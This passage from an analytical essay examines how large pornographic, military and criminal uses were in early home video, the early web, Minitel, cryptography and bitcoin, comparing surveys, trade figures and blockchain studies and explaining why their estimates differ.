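The dates are doubtful. According to the Museum of Broadcast Communications' *Home Video*, a Michigan businessman named Andre Blay asked the studios to let him sell their films on tape. Only Twentieth Century Fox, which was short of cash, agreed, and by late 1976 Blay was selling its films through a video club advertised in *TV Guide*. Both accounts could be right if Hollywood films took longer to reach ordinary shops, but then pornography was first only in those shops.

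The claim that pornography made up more than half of tape sales is plausible, because most studios were not yet releasing their films on tape. But no independent count from the late 1970s confirms it.

The later decline is better documented. Waterman's *Prerecorded Home Video and the Distribution of Theatrical Feature Films* gives trade figures for 1983, when adult films made up 14 per cent of the wholesale volume of recorded tapes and cinema films 67 per cent. A Video Software Dealers Association survey of 800 of its 7,500 member stores produced similar results. In stores that carried adult tapes, they made up 10 per cent of video sales in 1985 and 12.7 per cent in 1986 (Los Angeles Times, 1987).

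*USA Today* concluded from that survey that X-rated videos were the hottest thing in small video shops, while *Billboard* reported that their role was declining. The share of stores carrying them had fallen from 82.9 to 77 per cent, which supported *Billboard*. But if every store had the same total sales, adult videos' share of sales across all stores would have risen from about 8 to about 10 per cent.

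These figures are well below Coopersmith's "under 25 per cent", but they may be too low. A survey of general video dealers probably misses sex shops and mail order, and trade statistics sometimes left out pornography, as Waterman's table of distributors' market shares does. Estimates from the pornography trade are higher. In the later 1990s the magazine *Adult Video News* put adult titles at more than a quarter of all video revenue, though the Los Angeles Times' *Adult Video Revenue Is Put at $4.2 Billion a Year* noted that this was above most estimates. Pornography's share of recorded tapes in the mid-1980s was therefore probably between a tenth and a quarter. The share had almost certainly fallen by then, but the size of the fall depends on an early figure that nobody has confirmed.

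### What owners told the pollsters

The owner surveys come from a lawsuit that Universal and Disney brought against Sony in 1976. The two companies argued that people who taped their programmes at home were infringing copyright and that Sony was liable. Each side commissioned a telephone survey of owners in the summer of 1978. The trial judge, Ferguson (1979), set out the main results in *Universal City Studios v. Sony Corp. of Amer*.

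| | Studios' survey | Sony's survey |
|---|---|---|
| Pollster | Field Research | Crossley Surveys |
| Dates | 27 June to 7 July 1978 | 3 to 24 August 1978 |
| People interviewed | 805 | 998 |
| Recording to watch later | 75.4% of owners did this at least half the time | 96% had recorded programmes they would otherwise have missed |
| Keeping or rewatching | 55.8% had a library of ten tapes or fewer | 70.4% of programmes watched in the past month had been watched only once |

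The lawyers called the main practice time-shifting, which meant recording a programme, watching it once later and then erasing it. Sony's 96 per cent is weak evidence that this was the main use, because it includes anyone who had done it once. The studios' 75.4 per cent is more useful, although it combines owners who time-shifted half the time with those who did so mostly. Sony's survey also found that 82.4 per cent of the past month's recording was done while the owner was out or watching another channel. This is closer to a true usage share because it measures actual recording.

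The agreement between the surveys is more persuasive than any single figure. The studios wanted to show that owners were building film libraries, but their own pollster found that most were mainly time-shifting. In *Sony Corporation of America v. Universal City Studios, Inc*, Stevens (1984) wrote for the Supreme Court majority, which ruled in Sony's favour, and concluded from both surveys that time-shifting was the primary use for most owners. Justice Harry Blackmun, who dissented, noted that both parties accepted this. He also cited Sony's finding that entertainment shows made up more than 80 per cent of recorded programmes. Sport accounted for 7.3 per cent of use.

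Many owners kept some tapes, and more might have if tapes had been cheaper. A three-hour Betamax cassette cost about $21. William Griffiths, a client of the studios' law firm who had agreed to be a defendant, owned about 100 tapes. He had planned to build a library, but it proved too expensive, and he was recording over his older tapes.

The surveys are much weaker evidence about pornography. The case concerned the copying of broadcasts, so neither side had much reason to ask about adult tapes, and some owners would probably not have admitted to a telephone interviewer that they watched them. Nearly everyone interviewed also owned a Sony machine, with only 23 of the studios' 805 respondents owning another make. By 1979 VHS accounted for 55 per cent of recorder sales, and VHS owners may have watched more recorded films.

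Later evidence suggests these gaps did not reverse the result. In 1982 the ratings company Nielsen asked recorder owners to keep viewing diaries for four weeks. Waterman reports that they watched an average of 1.8 recorded tapes in that time, counting films of every kind. Some people may have left adult films out of their diaries, but they would have had to omit a great many to change the overall result.

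### Why both records can be right

An invented example shows how far adult tapes' share of prerecorded tape sales can differ from their share of video recorder use. Suppose 1,000 households each own a recorder, tape and watch 150 television programmes a year, and buy five blank tapes at $15 each. Together they also buy 1,200 adult tapes and 800 other films at $50 each, and watch each of these tapes five times.

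| Measure | Adult tapes | Other films | Television recordings | Adult share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded tapes bought | 1,200 | 800 | – | 60% |
| Money spent on tapes | $60,000 | $40,000 | $75,000 | 34% |
| Viewings | 6,000 | 4,000 | 150,000 | 4% |

Pornography makes up most of the recorded tapes bought but hardly any of the viewing. The households would have to watch each adult tape 125 times a year for pornography to match their television viewing.

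Waterman's figures for wholesale shipments to dealers allow a rough version of this calculation with real numbers.

| Year | Blank tapes | Recorded tapes | Recorded share of all tapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 10 million | 2.6 million | 21% |
| 1980 | 15 million | 3.8 million | 20% |
| 1981 | 23 million | 5.0 million | 18% |
| 1982 | 34 million | 5.5 million | 14% |
| 1983 | 57 million | 9.5 million | 14% |

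If half the recorded tapes in 1979 were pornographic, they numbered 1.3 million, or about 10 per cent of all tapes shipped. That figure overstates pornography's share of use, because an owner could record on the same blank tape dozens of times. If the 14 per cent for 1983 refers to the number of tapes and not their value, about 1.3 million of that year's 9.5 million recorded tapes were pornographic, or 2 per cent of all tapes. On these assumptions, the trade in adult tapes held steady while annual recorder sales rose from half a million to 4.1 million, much as the threshold model would predict for an early niche.

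A steady number of tapes could still have reached a growing audience, because by 1983 shops were renting most tapes out. The recorder changed how people watched pornography. The Los Angeles Times' *Sales Down, Problems Up for Adult Home-Video Industry* cites an estimate that the United States had about 1,500 adult cinemas at the start of the 1980s and fewer than 300 by the end of the decade, and attributes the decline to home video. That fits Coopersmith's argument about privacy. It also shows that a technology can transform the pornography business even if pornography isn't its main use.

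Barss may still be right that pornography played a large role in the first sales of recorders. The surveys covered how people used the machine, which does not establish why they bought it.

### VHS against Betamax

In a popular version of the claim, pornography also decided which recorder people bought. Sony supposedly kept adult films off Betamax, so buyers chose VHS. The Independent's *An age-old trade at the cutting edge* cites this story as proof that pornographers always pick the winning medium.

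But adult films were available on both systems. Barss looked into the story for his book *The Erotic Engine* and concluded it was a myth. Digital Trends' *Does porn still have the power to push new tech* reports that he found Sony's policy against pornography covered only material Sony produced itself. Esquire Middle East's *Is it true that the adult video market was the deciding factor?* reports that the adult industry released films on both formats to maximise its revenue.

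Barss attributes the result to recording time. The first Betamax tapes held only an hour, too little for most films, and VHS tapes held twice as much. Sony later narrowed the gap, and by the 1979 judgment it was selling a three-hour tape, but VHS kept an advantage. *Report on Home Video* (Lennon, 1980), a Canadian government survey of the industry, still listed Beta as having shorter tapes and a clearer picture.

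Bakker and Taalas (2007), in *The Irresistible Rise of Porn*, also think longer playing time probably gave VHS its lead. They say reliable evidence for the pornography story is hard to find, but they repeat the claim that Sony's policy kept adult films off Betamax. In their account, pornographers preferred VHS because its tapes were longer. In The Independent's version, pornographers chose VHS even though Betamax's short tapes and better picture suited them more. Because the two accounts give opposite views of which format suited pornographers, the story does not explain much.

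Recording time may not be the whole explanation either. The Museum of Broadcast Communications points out that RCA, General Electric and other American companies sold VHS machines under their own names. Once VHS had a majority of sales, rental shops stocked more VHS tapes, which gave new buyers another reason to choose VHS and could turn a small early advantage into a large one. VHS went from 55 per cent of recorder sales in 1979 to 70 per cent in 1983, and by 1986 Beta tapes made up 6.5 per cent of the stock in the dealers' survey.

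Pornography could have supplied part of that early advantage, since adult tapes probably had their largest share of the market in the late 1970s. But buyers of pornography would have to have favoured VHS more strongly than other buyers did, and nobody seems to have produced sales figures showing that. VHS's longer tapes appealed just as much to people who wanted to record a film or a football match.

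### The rise of film rental

Early sales figures and owner surveys did not suggest that the video recorder's future lay in renting Hollywood films. The first films on tape were expensive, and even in 1984 most cost $25 to $80 to buy, while renting one for a day or two cost $1 to $5. Under American copyright law, a shop didn't need the studio's permission to rent out a tape it had bought, so small businesses could open rental shops before Hollywood had settled on a plan for home video.

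By the time Waterman was writing, rentals made up 80 to 99 per cent of transactions at video retailers. Tape sales were a poor measure of viewing because a tape that a shop rented out fifty times counted as one sale.

Cheap rentals gave people a new reason to buy a recorder, and each new owner made it more worthwhile for studios to release films on tape. About 1 per cent of American homes had a recorder in 1980. Groskaufmanis's *What Films We May Watch* puts the number at 37 million homes by 1987, nearly half of all those with a television. The people interviewed in 1978 were a tiny and unusually well-off fraction of the eventual owners.

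Renting became important to the film business before it became the main use of the machine. Nielsen's diaries for 1983–84 reportedly showed little change from the low figure of 1982, and time-shifting still ranked first in surveys. The Museum of Broadcast Communications writes that most North American owners later came to use their recorders mainly for playing recorded tapes and rarely for time-shifting, but it cites no survey and gives no date for the change.

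The revenue figures are clearer. According to a table in *The Brave New Ancillary World*, home video brought in $280 million in 1980, or 7 per cent of the film industry's revenue. In 1990 it brought in $5.1 billion, or 38.6 per cent, which was more than domestic and foreign cinemas combined.

Well before the Betamax existed, some companies had predicted that people would want to watch films at home. In the 1960s American electronics and entertainment firms began planning disc players that would show recorded films but could not record. They expected people to buy discs as they bought phonograph records. RCA released its player in 1981, when it cost nearly as much as a video recorder, and stopped making it in 1984. These firms had not foreseen that people would rent films and play them on a machine designed to record television.

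## Search logs, site counts and revenue estimates: the early web

Search engines logged what their users typed, so the early web left a more direct record of use than the video recorder did, one that didn't depend on what people would admit in telephone interviews. Market researchers also estimated what people spent online, and computer scientists counted websites. Estimates of pornography's share from these sources range from under 2 per cent to about 70 per cent, mostly because they are shares of different totals.

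### What people typed into Excite

The Excite study drew on about a million queries each from September 1997, December 1999 and May 2001. The researchers took a random sample from each set and sorted it by hand into 11 topics. Six of the topics appear here.

| Topic | 1997 (2,414 queries) | 1999 (2,539 queries) | 2001 (2,453 queries) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entertainment or recreation | 19.9% | 7.5% | 6.6% |
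| Sex and pornography | 16.8% | 7.5% | 8.5% |
| Commerce, travel, employment or economy | 13.3% | 24.5% | 24.7% |
| Computers or Internet | 12.5% | 10.9% | 9.6% |
| People, places or things | 6.7% | 20.3% | 19.7% |
| Non-English or unknown | 4.1% | 6.8% | 11.3% |

Sex was not the leading topic in any of the three years. Entertainment ranked above it in 1997, and by 1999 commerce was first with nearly a quarter of queries.

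Some of these changes could be luck, because the percentages come from samples. The standard error of a share p in a sample of n queries is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

The standard error of the 1997 share for sex is √(0.168 × 0.832 / 2,414), or about 0.76 percentage points. Doubling it gives a rough 95 per cent margin of 1.5 points, so the true share was probably between 15.3 and 18.3 per cent. The standard error of a change between two years is the square root of the sum of the two years' squared standard errors.

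| Comparison | Difference | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, 1997 to 1999 | −9.3 points | ±1.8 |
| Sex, 1999 to 2001 | +1.0 point | ±1.5 |
| Commerce, 1997 to 1999 | +11.2 points | ±2.2 |
| Entertainment's lead over sex, 1997 | +3.1 points | ±2.4 |

The fall in sexual queries after 1997 is about five times its margin of error, far too large to be due to chance. The rise after 1999 is smaller than its margin of error. Even if nothing had changed, two samples of this size would differ by at least as much as that rise about one time in five.

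How researchers define a sexual query is a larger source of error. Spink, Koricich and colleagues (2004), in *Sexual Information Seeking on Web Search Engines*, studied February 2001 logs from two other search engines and counted a query as sexual only if it contained explicitly sexual words. By that rule, sexual queries made up 4.5 per cent of the total at AlltheWeb, whose users were largely European, and about 3.5 per cent at Alta Vista. An earlier study had put AlltheWeb's share for the same year at 10.8 per cent. Excite's category was also broad, and by 2001 many of its queries were about human sexuality, not pornography. If the Excite researchers judged borderline queries more strictly in 1999 than in 1997, that would explain part of the fall, though hardly all of it.

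Unclassifiable queries are a smaller problem. Their share rose by 2.7 percentage points between 1997 and 1999, so even if the whole increase came from sexual queries, the 1999 figure for sex would be only 10.2 per cent.

The choice of which queries to count can matter even more. The Independent reported an estimate by the computer scientist Harold Thimbleby that 47 per cent of the 11,000 most-repeated searches on one search engine were pornographic. A list of the most-repeated searches will exaggerate pornography's share, because people looking for pornography tend to type the same few words, while other searches are scattered across names, places and misspellings that hardly anyone else types. Spink and colleagues note that sexual words made up about a quarter of Excite's 63 most common search terms, although sexual searches were a small proportion of the total.

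The number of sexual searches across the web probably rose even as their share fell. Their share at Excite roughly halved between 1997 and 2001, but total searching probably more than doubled. *Declaration of Expert Witness Donna Hoffman*, a 1998 court document, cites growth of 40 to 50 per cent a year in the number of computers connected to the Internet. If searching grew by 40 per cent a year and Excite was typical, sexual searches increased by about 70 per cent over the period. The threshold model predicts that an early use will grow in this way while its share falls.

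### The same billion dollars in two totals

Revenue estimates put pornography's share much higher. The research firm Datamonitor estimated that pornographic sites took nearly 70 per cent of the $1.4 billion market for paid online content in the United States and Western Europe in 1998, according to Marketing Week's *Porn 'will continue to dominate Web revenue'* (1999). Another research firm, Forrester, found in 1998 that adult material accounted for 8 per cent of all online commerce, the E-Commerce Times (2000) reports.

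These estimates are compatible because the sums of money are nearly the same. Datamonitor's 70 per cent of $1.4 billion is $980 million, and Computerworld's *Net porn's in rude health* gives Forrester's figure for the American market as $1 billion. The percentages differ because Datamonitor divided by spending on online content and Forrester by all online spending, including books and plane tickets.

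Pornography made up most of Datamonitor's market because few other sites could charge. The E-Commerce Times notes that other services had tried to make visitors pay and then given up. Datamonitor's figures excluded advertising, so a newspaper site funded by advertising added nothing to the total, however many readers it had. The 70 per cent figure is therefore good evidence that pornographers could sell subscriptions when most publishers couldn't, but weak evidence of what people looked at.

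Secondary reports disagree about both estimates. Computerworld gives Forrester's share as "around a tenth" of online commerce rather than 8 per cent. If adult sales were $1 billion, those shares imply totals of $10 billion and $12.5 billion. Computerworld may only have rounded up, but it makes a more serious mistake with the Datamonitor estimate. It values adult content at around $1.4 billion in 1998, which was the size of the whole market. It may have confused 1998 with 1999, for which Marketing Week gives Datamonitor's pornography forecast as $1.39 billion out of $2.04 billion.

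The underlying sales figures are also uncertain. Most pornography companies were private and published no accounts. Malcolm Maclachlan, an analyst at the research firm IDC, told the E-Commerce Times that many exaggerated their success, since so much pornography was free. The fullest later account is *The Adult Online Entertainment Industry*, a chapter in a National Research Council report on protecting children from online pornography. It puts American revenue at about $1 billion a year in the early 2000s, with several million paying subscribers and perhaps as many as 10 million. Ten million people paying $20 a month, the bottom of the chapter's price range, would spend $2.4 billion a year. These figures are consistent only if far fewer people subscribed at any one time, which is possible because most cancelled within a month.

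Some of the revenue came from people who had not agreed to pay. In November 2001 several online pornography companies paid $30 million to settle US Federal Trade Commission charges that they had billed people for services advertised as free and had billed others who had never visited the sites.

### Sites, visitors and traffic

Pornography looks much smaller in a count of websites. The National Academies estimated that adult sites made up about 1.5 per cent of the web, but this figure came from research published in 1999 that counted servers, the computers that hold websites. The estimate assumes that servers hold the same number of sites on average, whatever their content.

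| Measure | Date | Adult share |
|---|---|---|
| Web servers | 1999 | 1.5% |
| Excite queries | 1999 | 7.5% |
| Online commerce | 1998 | 8% to 10% |
| American internet users who say they visit adult sites | five surveys to 2005 | 13% to 15% |
| Paid online content, US and Western Europe | 1998 | nearly 70% |

A server count gives an amateur's neglected home page the same weight as a site with millions of visitors. The National Academies, using industry figures, reported that about 70 million people a week looked at an adult site. Visits could be involuntary, though, because some sites used "mousetrapping", in which closing one window opened another, often belonging to a different pornographer who had paid for the visitor. Counts of visits or pages would include these involuntary visits.

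The available counts do not support the claim in Hoffman's declaration that sites with sexually explicit images were surely falling rapidly as a percentage of all sites. She gave no count, and she was testifying for plaintiffs challenging a law on online material harmful to minors. Rimm's 1995 survey found sexual images on fewer than 0.1 per cent of websites, and a survey four years later put the figure at 1.5 per cent of servers. The two surveys used different methods, so the share may not have risen.

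Survey answers are just as hard to reconcile. Computerworld cites a 1999 survey in which men spent on average 33 per cent of their online time viewing adult content. The 13 to 15 per cent in the table comes from Pew Research Center's *Adult Content Online*. In one Pew survey, 169 of 1,336 internet users said they visited adult sites or shared adult material. Four-fifths of those 169 were men, or about a fifth of all male users. If only a fifth of men viewed pornography, the average for all men could not be above 20 per cent of their online time, even if those men did nothing else online. Pew acknowledges that very few of the experts it spoke to believed its figures, and some respondents surely hid the truth. It is also possible that the 33 per cent covers only men who visited adult sites.

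Claims about traffic are the least reliable. Computerworld repeats an unsourced estimate that up to 80 per cent of all traffic in the early to mid-1990s was adult, which is almost certainly far too high. By Rimm's figures, Usenet accounted for 11.5 per cent of traffic on the main American network in August 1994, and the web's share had reached about 26 per cent by April 1995. Even if everything on both had been pornographic, it would have made up less than 40 per cent of the network's traffic.

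The National Academies reported, with better support, that the two largest individual buyers of bandwidth in the United States were pornography companies. But the largest buyers can still account for a small share of a market. Pictures also take up far more data than text, and people who never paid used most of these companies' bandwidth.

### How Rimm's figure travelled

Rimm's 83.5 per cent came from about 5,000 image posts in 32 newsgroups that he had chosen himself. That was a much narrower total than the one behind any of these estimates, but his figure had far more political influence. The many other shares in his article were all based on his own judgment of which newsgroups were pornographic.

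| Total | Pornographic share |
|---|---|
| Newsgroups available at one university | 2.9% |
| Usenet messages | about 3% |
| Posts in the 40 most popular newsgroups worldwide | 20.4% |
| Usenet data, measured in bytes | 22% |
| The 40 most-visited newsgroups at the university | 32.5% |
| Image posts in the 32 newsgroups | 83.5% |

In the other part of the study, on adult bulletin boards, Rimm's team mostly analysed the written descriptions that pornographers used to advertise the 917,410 items, rather than the items themselves. The team looked at only about 10,000 images, to check that the descriptions were accurate.

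Few people could object before publication because the *Georgetown Law Journal* gave *Time* early access on condition of secrecy. Hoffman warned the magazine about Rimm's methods but could not see the full study because of the same terms, as *Time* later acknowledged in a follow-up quoted by the EFF.

*Time* then cut an important sentence that distinguished bulletin boards from Usenet and the Internet. The article's writer, Philip Elmer-DeWitt, told the Associated Press that he had to cut 50 lines and removed that sentence because it was one of the clumsiest in the story (*Internet Porn Survey Debated*, 1995). He said he regretted not making the difference clearer, but that *Time* was not responsible for how Senator Grassley had described the study.

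In his Senate speech on 26 June, the day the *Time* issue came out, Grassley stressed that the research came from Carnegie Mellon University and not from "some religious organization" (Grassley, 1995, *Cyberporn*). He also had the *Time* article printed in the Congressional Record after his remarks, including its much lower figure for pornography's share of Usenet messages.

The Senate had already voted 84 to 16 for the online indecency measure that became law in 1996, so Rimm's figure cannot explain that vote. According to a German reporter cited by the EFF, the *Time* story later added to alarm in Europe, which culminated in the online service CompuServe blocking Usenet newsgroups under pressure from a German prosecutor.

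Hoffman and Novak (1995) posted their criticism of Rimm's article, *A Detailed Analysis of the Conceptual, Logical, and Methodological Flaws*, on the web within two weeks. Rimm posted a reply, and the two sides linked to each other's pages so that readers could compare them. Hoffman and Novak objected, among other things, that Rimm had no evidence for calling the trade in sexual images perhaps the largest recreational use of computer networks. He had counted what people posted on Usenet, not what they traded. Godwin similarly told the Associated Press that the Internet produced good information about how much people posted but not about who was reading it.

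Even so, some specialists were still misreporting the study nine years later. Spink and colleagues cited it as evidence that the web was full of pornographic pictures, and named bulletin boards and Usenet as the main places to find them. Neither was part of the web, and Rimm had found hardly any pornographic pictures on the web itself.

### Email and Minitel

Search logs leave out email, which was probably the main early use of the internet. In Pew's surveys for 2002, more than nine in ten American internet users sent or read email. On a typical day, 49 per cent of users did so, while 29 per cent used a search engine. Sex's share of Excite queries therefore covers only searching, which most users did not do on a given day. These surveys came a year after the last Excite sample, but email's lead was probably larger in the 1990s, when there was less on the web to search for.

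Email, the most common use of the network, barely appears in the revenue estimates either. People usually got an address with their Internet subscription or from an employer, and paid nothing per message. Many households may have paid for Internet access mainly to use email, but neither Datamonitor's estimate for paid content nor Forrester's for online commerce would have included those fees as spending on email.

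Minitel is a much stronger case of early sexual use than the web. In the early 1980s, France's telephone authority began giving households terminals so that they could look up telephone numbers on a screen instead of in a printed directory. Private companies soon offered other services, including sexual chat lines known as *messageries roses*, which users paid for by the minute through their telephone bills. American Heritage estimated that sex made up a third to a half of early Minitel traffic. That is at least double sex's share of Excite queries in 1997 and several times its share in 2001.

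That estimate also depends on whether "traffic" means calls or time. Suppose a household makes ten two-minute calls to look up telephone numbers and one 20-minute call to a chat line. Chat then accounts for half its connection time but only one of its 11 calls. Chat lines earned money by the minute, so connection time would be a better guide to their revenue than to how many people used them.

Minitel's terminals were free, so the price of the machine cannot explain why sexual chat was so prominent. Users did pay to chat, but chatting was private and took no special skill. The telephone company collected the payment, so chat lines did not have to persuade strangers to hand over their card details. Early web pornographers had no such arrangement. Danni Ashe, who ran one of the best-known adult sites, told the E-Commerce Times that credit cards worked poorly for small payments, and that a site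 had to sell something worth $10 or $20 to make a card transaction worthwhile.

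## Procurement, licence and transaction records: cryptography and drones

Governments were the main users of cryptography for most of its history. By the late 1990s it was also part of ordinary shopping, because the card payments that early web shops and pornographers depended on were usually encrypted. Drones began with the armed forces. Cryptography and drones should therefore be among the best cases for the claim that military use comes first, and cryptocurrency, which is built on cryptography, should be the best case for the claim that criminal use does.

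### From armies to web browsers

A cipher turns a message into a form that only someone with the right key can read. Rulers, generals and ambassadors relied on ciphers for centuries, and Venice had a salaried codebreaker, Giovanni Soro, from 1506. Merchants used codes too, but Victorian firms bought code books for their telegrams mainly to save money, because telegraph companies charged by the word.

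Sales of the Enigma machine suggest that governments dominated the use of cryptography because armies, unlike most companies, had secrets worth the price of the machine. The German engineer Arthur Scherbius began marketing it to businesses in 1923, but few of them wanted it. The German navy adopted it in 1926 and the army soon afterwards, and the armed forces went on to use tens of thousands.

Banks became large users of cryptography once they began sending payment instructions and cash-machine requests over telephone lines. IBM developed one of its early ciphers for a cash-dispensing system at Lloyds Bank in Britain. In 1977 the US National Bureau of Standards adopted a revised IBM design as the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which used a 56-bit key and so allowed about 72 quadrillion possible keys. The government intended the standard for its own unclassified data, but banks also used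 it to protect customers' PINs and transfers between institutions. Nobody counted the users of DES, but the United States had about 80,000 cash machines by 1990, which gives a rough idea of the scale.

With DES, the sender and the receiver must already share a secret key. A bank can load the key into its own machines, but a shop can't do that for customers it has never met. In 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a way for two strangers to agree on a key over a line that others can overhear. Netscape used such methods, known as public-key cryptography, in SSL, which it built into its web browser in the mid-1990s to protect card numbers and passwords. Web shopping therefore had to wait for a further invention as well as for cheaper computers.

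The research company Netcraft found only a few thousand websites using SSL encryption in 1996, and about a million by 2009. Pornographers were early customers for web encryption, but adult material made up 8 to 10 per cent of online commerce in 1998, according to Forrester.

Most web pages were still sent unencrypted because site owners had to buy a certificate and set it up. That changed when companies made encryption the default. In April 2016, WhatsApp finished encrypting the messages of all its more than one billion users, who did not have to do anything. Google's figures show that encrypted pages rose from between 30 and 45 per cent of those loaded in Chrome in 2015 to at least 95 per cent around 2020.

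| Period | Leading new users | Rough scale |
|---|---|---|
| 1926–1945 | German armed forces | tens of thousands of Enigma machines |
| By 1990 | Banks | about 80,000 American cash machines |
| 1996 | Web shops | a few thousand sites |
| 2016 | People sending messages | over a billion WhatsApp users |

The table's units differ, so it supports only order-of-magnitude comparisons. Armies almost certainly encrypt far more today than they did in 1945, but they must account for a tiny fraction of all encrypted messages. Criminals are not the main users at any of these stages, and they use encryption now because nearly everyone with a phone does.

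### How much of bitcoin was crime

Bitcoin, which started in January 2009, lets strangers pay one another online without a bank. Two teams of economists used its public record of transactions, the blockchain, to estimate how much of its use was illegal. One arrived at nearly half and the other at under 3 per cent.

Foley, Karlsen and Putniņš (2019), in *Sex, drugs, and bitcoin*, produced the higher figure. They took every transaction up to April 2017 and grouped the addresses that belonged to the same user. If one payment draws on addresses A and B, and another draws on B and C, the same user must control all three. This gave them about 106 million users. The true number is lower, because someone who never combines two sets of addresses is counted as two users.

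They then listed known offenders. Police seizures of bitcoin identified 1,016 users and posts on darknet forums another 448. Nearly all the rest, about six million, had sent money to or received it from one of 17 darknet markets, hidden online marketplaces for drugs and other illegal goods. The listed users were less than 6 per cent of all users but made 32 per cent of the transactions.

The economists used two methods to estimate how many offenders the list had missed. The first was based on trading partners. They put the known offenders in an illegal group and everyone else in a legal one, moved anyone who traded disproportionately with the other group, and repeated this until nobody moved. The second was based on behaviour, such as sending coins through services that disguise their origin, and allowed for police not catching offenders at random. Illegal users' share of transactions was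 45.7 per cent by the first method and 46.7 per cent by the second. This agreement is only partly reassuring, because both methods started from the same list.

The illegal share of transactions, which averaged 46 per cent, also changed greatly over time. It was between 60 and 80 per cent for much of the period. Illegal use began growing rapidly three or four years before legal use did, but legal users then arrived in huge numbers.

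| | Illegal users | Legal users | Illegal share of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2016 | 21 million | 21 million | 50% |
| April 2017 | 27 million | 77 million | 26% |

The number of illegal users grew by almost 30 per cent while their share halved. The threshold model predicts this pattern for an early niche, and military purchases of integrated circuits followed the same pattern.

Some of the fall in share came from offenders moving to rival currencies. In August 2016 AlphaBay, one of the largest darknet markets, began accepting Monero, a cryptocurrency designed to conceal who is paying. Foley and colleagues estimate that illegal users' bitcoin transactions then fell by about 90,000 a day, from about 217,000. Some of these users may have returned to bitcoin later. In bitcoin data alone, part of this move would have looked like a decline in crime.

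### Why the second estimate is so much lower

Makarov and Schoar (2021), in *Blockchain Analysis of the Bitcoin Market*, found that illegal transactions, scams and gambling together made up less than 3 per cent of bitcoin volume. They relied more on identifying organisations than on inference. Their database contained 1,043 named organisations, including 393 currency exchanges and 151 darknet markets and other illegal services, and they measured how much bitcoin went to each type between 2015 and 2021.

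The first difference is between counting payments and adding up their value. Illegal users made many small payments, so in Foley and colleagues' own results they accounted for 46 per cent of transactions but 23 per cent of dollar value.

The second difference is the denominator. Foley and colleagues wanted to study purchases of goods and services, so they removed 88 million transactions involving exchanges, where people swap bitcoin for dollars or other currencies. Makarov and Schoar kept those transactions and found that exchanges and trading desks accounted for about 80 per cent of all volume. If the 23 per cent applies only to the remaining fifth, it is about 5 per cent of total volume.

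| Measure | Illegal share |
|---|---|
| Transactions, without exchanges (Foley and colleagues) | 46% |
| Dollar value, without exchanges (Foley and colleagues) | 23% |
| Dollar value, if exchanges and trading are 80% of the total | about 5% |
| Volume, including exchanges, scams and gambling (Makarov and Schoar) | under 3% |

The third row is a rough calculation, since the two studies cover different years and define exchanges differently. Putting the exchanges back affects the number of transactions far less than their value, because traders move large sums. Illegal users would still have made about 140 million of 391 million transactions, or 36 per cent.

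The estimates also differ in dollar terms, so the denominator cannot fully explain the gap. Foley and colleagues put illegal activity at about $76 billion a year in April 2017. For 2020, Makarov and Schoar traced $1.6 billion to darknet markets and services, $550 million to scams and $16 million to ransom payments. Their total of about $2.2 billion is roughly one thirty-fifth of the Foley estimate.

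Makarov and Schoar think that the earlier study counted some of the same money repeatedly. They calculate that 90 per cent of all recorded bitcoin volume has no economic meaning, because it consists of users moving coins between their own addresses. If a thief passes $1,000 through ten new addresses to hide its origin, the blockchain shows $10,000 of transfers, although nobody has bought or sold anything. The trading-partner method would tend to label all ten addresses as illegal users. This is a strong objection to the $76 billion figure but a weaker one to the percentages, because legal users and exchanges also move coins between addresses, which inflates the total too.

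Makarov and Schoar's own figure, by contrast, is too low and is best read as a minimum. They could count money as illegal only if it reached an address they had identified, and criminals try not to be identified.

Makarov and Schoar better explain bitcoin's total volume, most of which was speculation. Foley and colleagues come closer on what people bought with bitcoin, and illegal goods were probably the leading purchase for several years. Makarov and Schoar's measurements start in 2015, so they can't rule out that crime made up a large share of all volume when darknet markets were new. Bitcoin payments between about 2012 and 2015 are among the best examples in the popular account for the idea that crime comes first. But they were a small, late use of cryptography, which banks had already been using for more than thirty years.

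### Illicit cryptocurrency in 2025 and 2026

More recent estimates cover many cryptocurrencies and come mostly from companies that sell tracing services. TRM Labs' *2026 Crypto Crime Report* (2026) puts illicit volume at $158 billion in 2025, up from $64.5 billion in 2024. Torpey's *Illicit Crypto Flows Climbed to $154 Billion in 2025* reports that Chainalysis, a rival firm, estimated at least $154 billion, an increase of 162 per cent. TRM put the illicit share of all activity at only 1.2 per cent, slightly less than the year before, and Chainalysis put it below 1 per cent, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Crypto crime explodes* (2026).

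TRM is unusually open about how much the illicit share depends on the total. It calls overall blockchain volume "a noisy denominator" because automated trading and circular transfers inflate it, and it now divides by activity that involves services it can recognise. It also compares illicit volume with the money leaving exchanges and similar businesses, which it regards as the money available to spend. By that measure the share was 2.7 per cent. Infosecurity Magazine's *Illicit Crypto Activity Hits Record $158bn in 2025* quotes the same report as giving 1.5 per cent rather than 1.2, so even the headline share seems to have changed between versions.

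TRM attributes $72 billion of the 2025 total to A7A5, a digital token tied to the Russian rouble and under Western sanctions, so the jump that year was mostly not drug dealing or fraud. Without A7A5, the total would have been about $86 billion, almost the same as in 2021. TRM says that not all A7A5 trading is sanctions evasion, and that some of the growth comes from governments sanctioning more organisations and from its own better tracing. A payment can therefore enter the crime figures because its recipient has been added to a sanctions list. Chainalysis' *Crypto Sanctions* (2026) reports a 694 per cent rise in state-driven evasion, and names Russia and Iran. Much of what these firms now count as crypto crime is governments trying to pay for things during conflicts, which the popular account would classify as war.

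First estimates also tend to be too low. Chainalysis' *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025) put the illicit share for 2024 at 0.14 per cent and said it would rise as investigators identified more addresses. Transparency International U.S. (2026), an anti-corruption group, advises treating both companies' figures as "directional rather than definitive". That seems right for the totals, but the finding that illicit use is a low single-digit share of volume is more secure, because even doubling TRM's figure would leave it under 3 per cent.

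A small share of transactions can still do great harm. In October 2026 thieves took $6.4 billion from the exchange Binance, the largest cryptocurrency theft on record according to Chainalysis' *The $6.4 Billion Binance Exploit* (2026). That was more than twice the $2.87 billion that TRM counted across nearly 150 hacks in all of 2025.

### Tor: counting sites and counting people

Tor is free software that hides who is visiting which website by passing each connection through several computers. Foley and colleagues note that the US Navy developed it. The navy needed outsiders to use it too, because if only its own staff had used it, every Tor connection would have revealed a navy user. People can use Tor to visit ordinary websites and also hidden services, such as darknet markets, which conceal their own location and can be opened only through Tor.

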